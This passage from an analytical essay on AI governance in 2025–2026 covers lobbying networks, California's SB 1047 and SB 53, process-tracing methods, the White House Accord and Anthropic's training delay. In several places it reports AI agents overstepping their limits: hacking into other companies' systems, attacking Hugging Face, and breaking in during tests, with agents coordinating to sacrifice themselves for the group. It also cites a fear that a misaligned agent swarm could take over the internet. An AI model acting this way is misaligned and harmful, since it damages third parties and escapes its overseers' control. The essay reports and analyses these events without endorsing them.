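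Both networks also avoided tying themselves to one party. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, and 28% supported Democrats. Public First looks mainly Democratic only because of its spending on Bores's race. Excluding that race, its Republican arm spent more than twice as much as its Democratic one.

### "Doomers" and regulatory capture

Opponents of AI regulation often call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and accuse them of helping large companies shut out competitors. Andreessen made an influential version of this argument in a June 2023 essay, where he compared AI's critics to the coalition behind the US ban on alcohol. Baptists in that coalition sincerely thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers profited from the ban. He argued that the sincere believers in AI's dangers were similarly helping executives who wanted the government to protect them from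 competition.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Axios reported that in late 2026 he applied the phrase "regulatory capture" to Amodei's proposals for federal limits on frontier AI.

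Amodei replied in 2025 that Anthropic preferred a federal standard, and that the California law it supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the claim about startups, but it doesn't show whether the law helps Anthropic against rivals of its own size, or whether Anthropic would support a rule that cost it more than them. Public First is also easy to criticize because it relies on Anthropic and its staff. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports the suspicion that Anthropic backs policies that would benefit its business.

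Advocates who receive no money from Anthropic can reply more simply that, by Carpenter and Moss's definition, spending $37.6 million to elect people who will override state safety laws looks at least as much like capture as supporting those laws does. But calling both strategies "capture" doesn't show which rules are better.

### Trump's statements

Trump's rhetoric became less hostile during the fall of 2026. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, though he conceded that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management.

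These statements are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary commitments like the September accord. They suggest that the "hoax" remark did not reflect a settled party position like the one that formed on climate change. They don't show that advocates persuaded him, since he had also seen the break-ins by AI agents, the polls and an election in which his party lost Congress.

### Whether advocacy caused the backlash

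The case for blaming safety advocates rests mainly on timing. California's legislature passed a major AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future launched that August. Kovacevich thinks the launch was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws, and told Rogelberg that without that support he didn't think "any of this would have happened necessarily". His trade group represents technology companies, so he isn't neutral, but the choice of Bores as the main target fits his account.

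Other evidence suggests that the industry would have organized anyway. The cryptocurrency industry built Fairshake without facing a comparable movement warning of extinction. The House voted to block state AI laws before New York passed the RAISE Act, and most of the roughly 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 had nothing to do with catastrophe. Trump's December 2025 order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, a concern that comes from a different tradition of criticism. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the group would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", a phrase that could describe almost any of these laws.

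Advocacy probably influenced when the industry mobilized and whom it attacked first more than whether it mobilized at all. If so, staying quiet would have spared Bores $8 million of hostile advertising, but AI regulation would still have faced a well-funded opponent. Advocates have more control over how closely voters associate safety rules with one company or party. Public First spent money on both parties, but its dependence on Anthropic gives Republicans who already distrust the company a reason to oppose the rules. The early sign of real polarization would be if Republican legislators who had supported AI safety rules stopped supporting them while their voters' opinions stayed the same.

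## Tracing causes: California's AI laws and the company slowdowns of 2026

Researchers use process tracing to study why one governor signed a bill or why one company delayed a model. They check whether each step in a claimed chain of causes left the evidence it should have. Polls and election results can't show the reasons for single decisions like these.

### Evidence that rules a claim out and evidence that nearly proves it

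A protest can have made a company postpone a model only if the executives knew about the protest before they decided. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of requirement a "hoop test", because a claim that can't get through the hoop is rejected. Passing the test proves little, since executives ignore plenty of protests they know about.

A "smoking-gun test" works the other way round. An email in which the chief executive tells the board to postpone the model because of the protest would nearly prove the claim. Failing to find such an email would hardly count against the claim, because executives rarely write such things down. The table uses invented numbers and a claim that starts with a 50% chance of being true.

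| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim's probability if found | Claim's probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives discussed the protest before deciding (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| An email gives the protest as the reason (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

If a claim starts at 50% probability, its probability once the evidence is found is the chance of finding that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. For the email, that is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.

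Researchers then run the same tests on rival explanations. The rivals may all be partly true, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence against another. It counts against a rival only when researchers would be surprised to find it if that rival were the main cause.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are groups that help draft and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included Encode, one of the groups OpenAI later subpoenaed, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and other very large harms.

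Much of the AI industry opposed the bill. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had happened. Wiener made many of the requested changes in mid-August. About a week later, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI wrote to oppose it and argued that such rules should be federal. The match between Anthropic's requests and Wiener's changes is close to smoking-gun evidence that the company influenced the text.

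After the legislature passed the bill, both sides appealed to Newsom. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked him to sign it, as did Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors and directors. Google, Meta, the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Polls conducted for groups that favored the bill found that large majorities supported it, while a California Chamber of Commerce poll that described it less favorably found more opposition than support.

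Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The same day, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop a better approach.

### The working group and SB 53

Li led the resulting working group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers, but it didn't endorse a bill.

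Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January with only two ideas from the old bill, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the report, he added the disclosure and incident-reporting rules. He also proposed independent audits starting in 2030 but dropped them before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. OpenAI never did. It had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements, and the final text allows something like this for incident reports. Several trade groups stayed opposed. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

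| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | The same |
| Duty to prevent catastrophe | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
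| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down | None |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, if the violation caused or threatened harm | $1 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 but is $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to say what it will do about catastrophic risk and then do it. SB 1047 would also have let the state argue that the company's measures weren't good enough.

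### Why Newsom signed the second bill

One explanation is that outside pressure had made some law unavoidable. In its simple form this fails a hoop test, because the celebrities, the employees' letter and the most intense press coverage all came in 2024, and Newsom still vetoed SB 1047. A modified version survives because Newsom announced the expert working group on the day of the veto, which suggests he didn't think he could reject the bill and offer nothing. Without SB 1047 there might have been no working group.

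The second explanation is that the experts were responsible. It passes its hoop test, since Wiener's July additions match the report's recommendations from the month before, and Newsom's office cited the report when he signed. But Newsom would have cited it even if he had decided to sign for other reasons, and most of the recommendations were already in SB 1047. The group's main contribution may have been political cover, since its leaders included a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Newsom could use that cover even if the report had not persuaded him.

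The third candidate cause is SB 53's weaker text. The bill left out the duties that companies had fought hardest, and several companies already published safety policies by 2025, so requiring one added little to what they were doing. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold. The threshold therefore can't have been decisive, but SB 53 did require less of the companies above it.

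Newsom probably would not have signed a stronger bill, and the report made it easier for him to reverse himself. Pressure best explains why a bill on this subject reached him twice. The US Senate had also refused in July 2025 to block state AI laws, which removed one reason for California to wait.

The documents most likely to settle the matter are the memos Newsom's staff wrote about each bill, their records of calls from companies and donors, and the drafts they exchanged with Wiener's office in 2025. If the staff wrote in a 2024 memo that the governor would accept disclosure rules but not liability, the experts would deserve less credit. California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so researchers may have to wait for an archive or a memoir.

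### New York and Illinois as checks

New York's RAISE Act helps to separate the explanations because the state had no expert group like California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed this ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. She was the second governor to accept disclosure rules but reject a power to stop releases, which supports the weaker-text explanation. But Hochul could copy a law that California's experts had already made respectable, so New York doesn't clearly show what happens without them.

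In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Wiener had dropped that requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. The Illinois law shows that a bill can be stronger than SB 53 and still pass, at least after other states have passed AI laws.

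### The sequence in 2026

The slowdown statements of 2026 came so close together that their order matters a good deal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into other companies' systems |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| July 30 to September 9 | Anthropic discloses four break-ins by its own models during tests |
| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation of the OpenAI incident |
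| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace, and rivals back him |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord |
| November 3 | Democrats win control of Congress |
| November 19 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| November 30 | Amodei announces a training delay |

### Amodei's September call

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. It proposes that they give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. The proposal excludes a halt to training. Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" to him in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

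He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Process tracing can narrow down when he changed his mind. In his earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was online by June 10, he already worried that political institutions were far too slow for AI. In July he signed the employees' statement, which called for tools that would make a slowdown possible. By September 12 he wanted the slowdown itself. METR's report came out in between, and he links to it when he describes how the agents sacrificed themselves for the group. This is fairly good evidence that he was influenced by both the incident and METR's account of it, which inside access made possible.

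The employees' influence is clearest in Amodei's wording. He took his title from their statement and linked to its website. This shows that they gave him a name for the idea, but not that they changed his mind. Coxon also resigned during this period, but Amodei doesn't list the resignation among his reasons. That omission is only weak evidence that it didn't influence him, since few executives would credit an employee who had just accused the company of acting irresponsibly.

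Persuasion from inside OpenAI seems to have failed before the incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The break-ins may have influenced the company more than the warnings did.

### Why rivals agreed within hours

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on that Saturday. Executives don't usually change strategy that quickly, so they must have already been considering a slower pace, known the essay was coming, or seen little to lose by agreeing. There is evidence that Sam Altman was already considering it, since he had said over the summer that companies might have to pace development.

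Commercial motives could explain the statements just as well. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that applies to everyone keeps the leaders in front. OpenAI also had investors to reassure after the break-ins. Ingham (*Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race*, 2026) notes that the company was pushing its stock market listing into 2027. Altman later said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

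A worried executive and a calculating one would have posted much the same endorsement, so it can't tell them apart.

### The White House Accord and the federal bills

The accord of September 29 asks companies that train frontier models to set up four layers of checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as internal controls, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

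The text says companies should make sure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, which is a clue to what prompted it. Mascellino connects this clause to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and such a specific clause would be surprising without them.

It is harder to say whether the accord owed anything to Amodei. He says in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But an auditor who checks controls has less access than an evaluator who works alongside employees, and proposals for outside audits go back at least to SB 1047. A desire to avoid stricter rules explains the accord at least as well. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies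 instead of regulating them. The signers also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord did have some effect, since Reuters reported on December 3 that all six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three large proposals, none of which had become law. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and both ideas appear in Amodei's essays. He may have influenced the drafters, or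 he and they may have drawn on the same think tanks and researchers. Federal lobbying reports can't show which happened, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not the wording it asked for.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

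Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident at the company had caused the delay. That rules out a new emergency, but the summer's events could still have contributed. In September he had urged every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and one would expect his own company to raise its internal standard as a result.

Others wondered whether the delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway, which would make the announcement safety-washing. This explanation has its own hoop test, since a real delay requires that Anthropic had planned a November start before it decided to wait. Another reader pointed to the transferred staff as a separate sacrifice,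 and thought slowing down had become easier because Chinese companies were falling behind.

The stock market's reaction is weak evidence about commercial motives. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors who expected the company to lose its lead because of the delay should have sold. But the shares had been volatile since the listing, and the essay announcing the delay also proposed legislation, so the rise can't be attributed to the delay.

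The size of the effect is also in dispute. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, since a company can lose customers during a delay that barely changes when the technology becomes dangerous.

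The 14-day wait may matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is automating AI research, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research and about four weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure isn't independent confirmation. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was unimpressed and changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85 kilometers an hour.

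The incidents are the best-supported cause of the autumn's events as a whole. Amodei cites them, the accord's wording reflects them, and they came first. The evidence for inside persuasion is weaker and mostly concerns vocabulary and the METR report. Public pressure passes its hoop tests easily, because executives and politicians could see the polls, but no public evidence ties it to a particular decision. Commercial motives probably affected which steps companies chose, since all of them endorsed a shared slowdown but only Anthropic is known to have postponed a training run without citing an incident.

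Documents that may already exist could change these judgments.

| Decision | Most useful document | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call | Dated drafts of the essay | Whether his argument changed after METR's report or Coxon's resignation |
| Rivals' support | Messages between the companies before September 12 | Whether they had agreed in advance |
| The accord | Drafts with each company's edits | Who proposed the audits, and whether anyone removed binding terms |
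| The federal bills | Drafts and staff notes of meetings | Whose wording the legislators used |
| The training delay | Training schedules and computing reservations from before the decision | Whether the November start was real |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to check the last of these without publishing anything confidential.

### The dispute over credit

According to the essay *The invisible side of AI governance*, few insiders appear in accounts like this one because an adviser who takes public credit for an official's decision may not be invited back. Its author, a co-founder of CeSIA, asks who convinced Rishi Sunak about AI risks, who negotiated the Seoul commitments and who briefed the US government after Anthropic announced Mythos, and admits to not knowing in many cases. After readers took the list as a boast, the author added that CeSIA had been absent from the vast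 majority of those discussions.

CeSIA measures its influence partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the world has influenced CeSIA rather than the reverse. Comparing drafts would be a stronger test. The essay says that a UNESCO working group's draft on red lines for AI covered how people use AI but not how AI systems behave, and that CeSIA wrote the missing section. Anyone with both drafts could check that. Otherwise, private advice gets little correction because outsiders can't see it.

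Public campaigners, by contrast, have reason to announce victories because they need members and donors, and they can nearly always point to a recent protest. In the second half of 2026, a company announcement on almost any date would have come within about two weeks of a march, a resignation or a newly disclosed incident. The fact that an announcement followed one of these events is therefore very weak evidence that the event caused it.

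Executives claim credit as well. Amodei argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that candidates may name a practice partly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters for hiring. Rivals' recruiting records from before and after such messages would be better evidence than Amodei's impression.

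Inside and outside work can also be impossible to separate because one uses the other. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French supporters of red lines for AI outnumbered opponents nine to one, and it shows the result to political advisers in private meetings to assure them that they can safely back the idea. If a minister then acts, both public opinion and the meetings contributed to the decision.

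Knowing who caused something can matter little if the effect was small. If safety staff raised the chance of Anthropic's six-week delay by 20 percentage points, then by the AI Futures Project's estimate they postponed dangerous capabilities by about half a day on average. Getting Anthropic to keep the 14-day wait for every model would matter far more, but at the end of November the wait was still an experiment.
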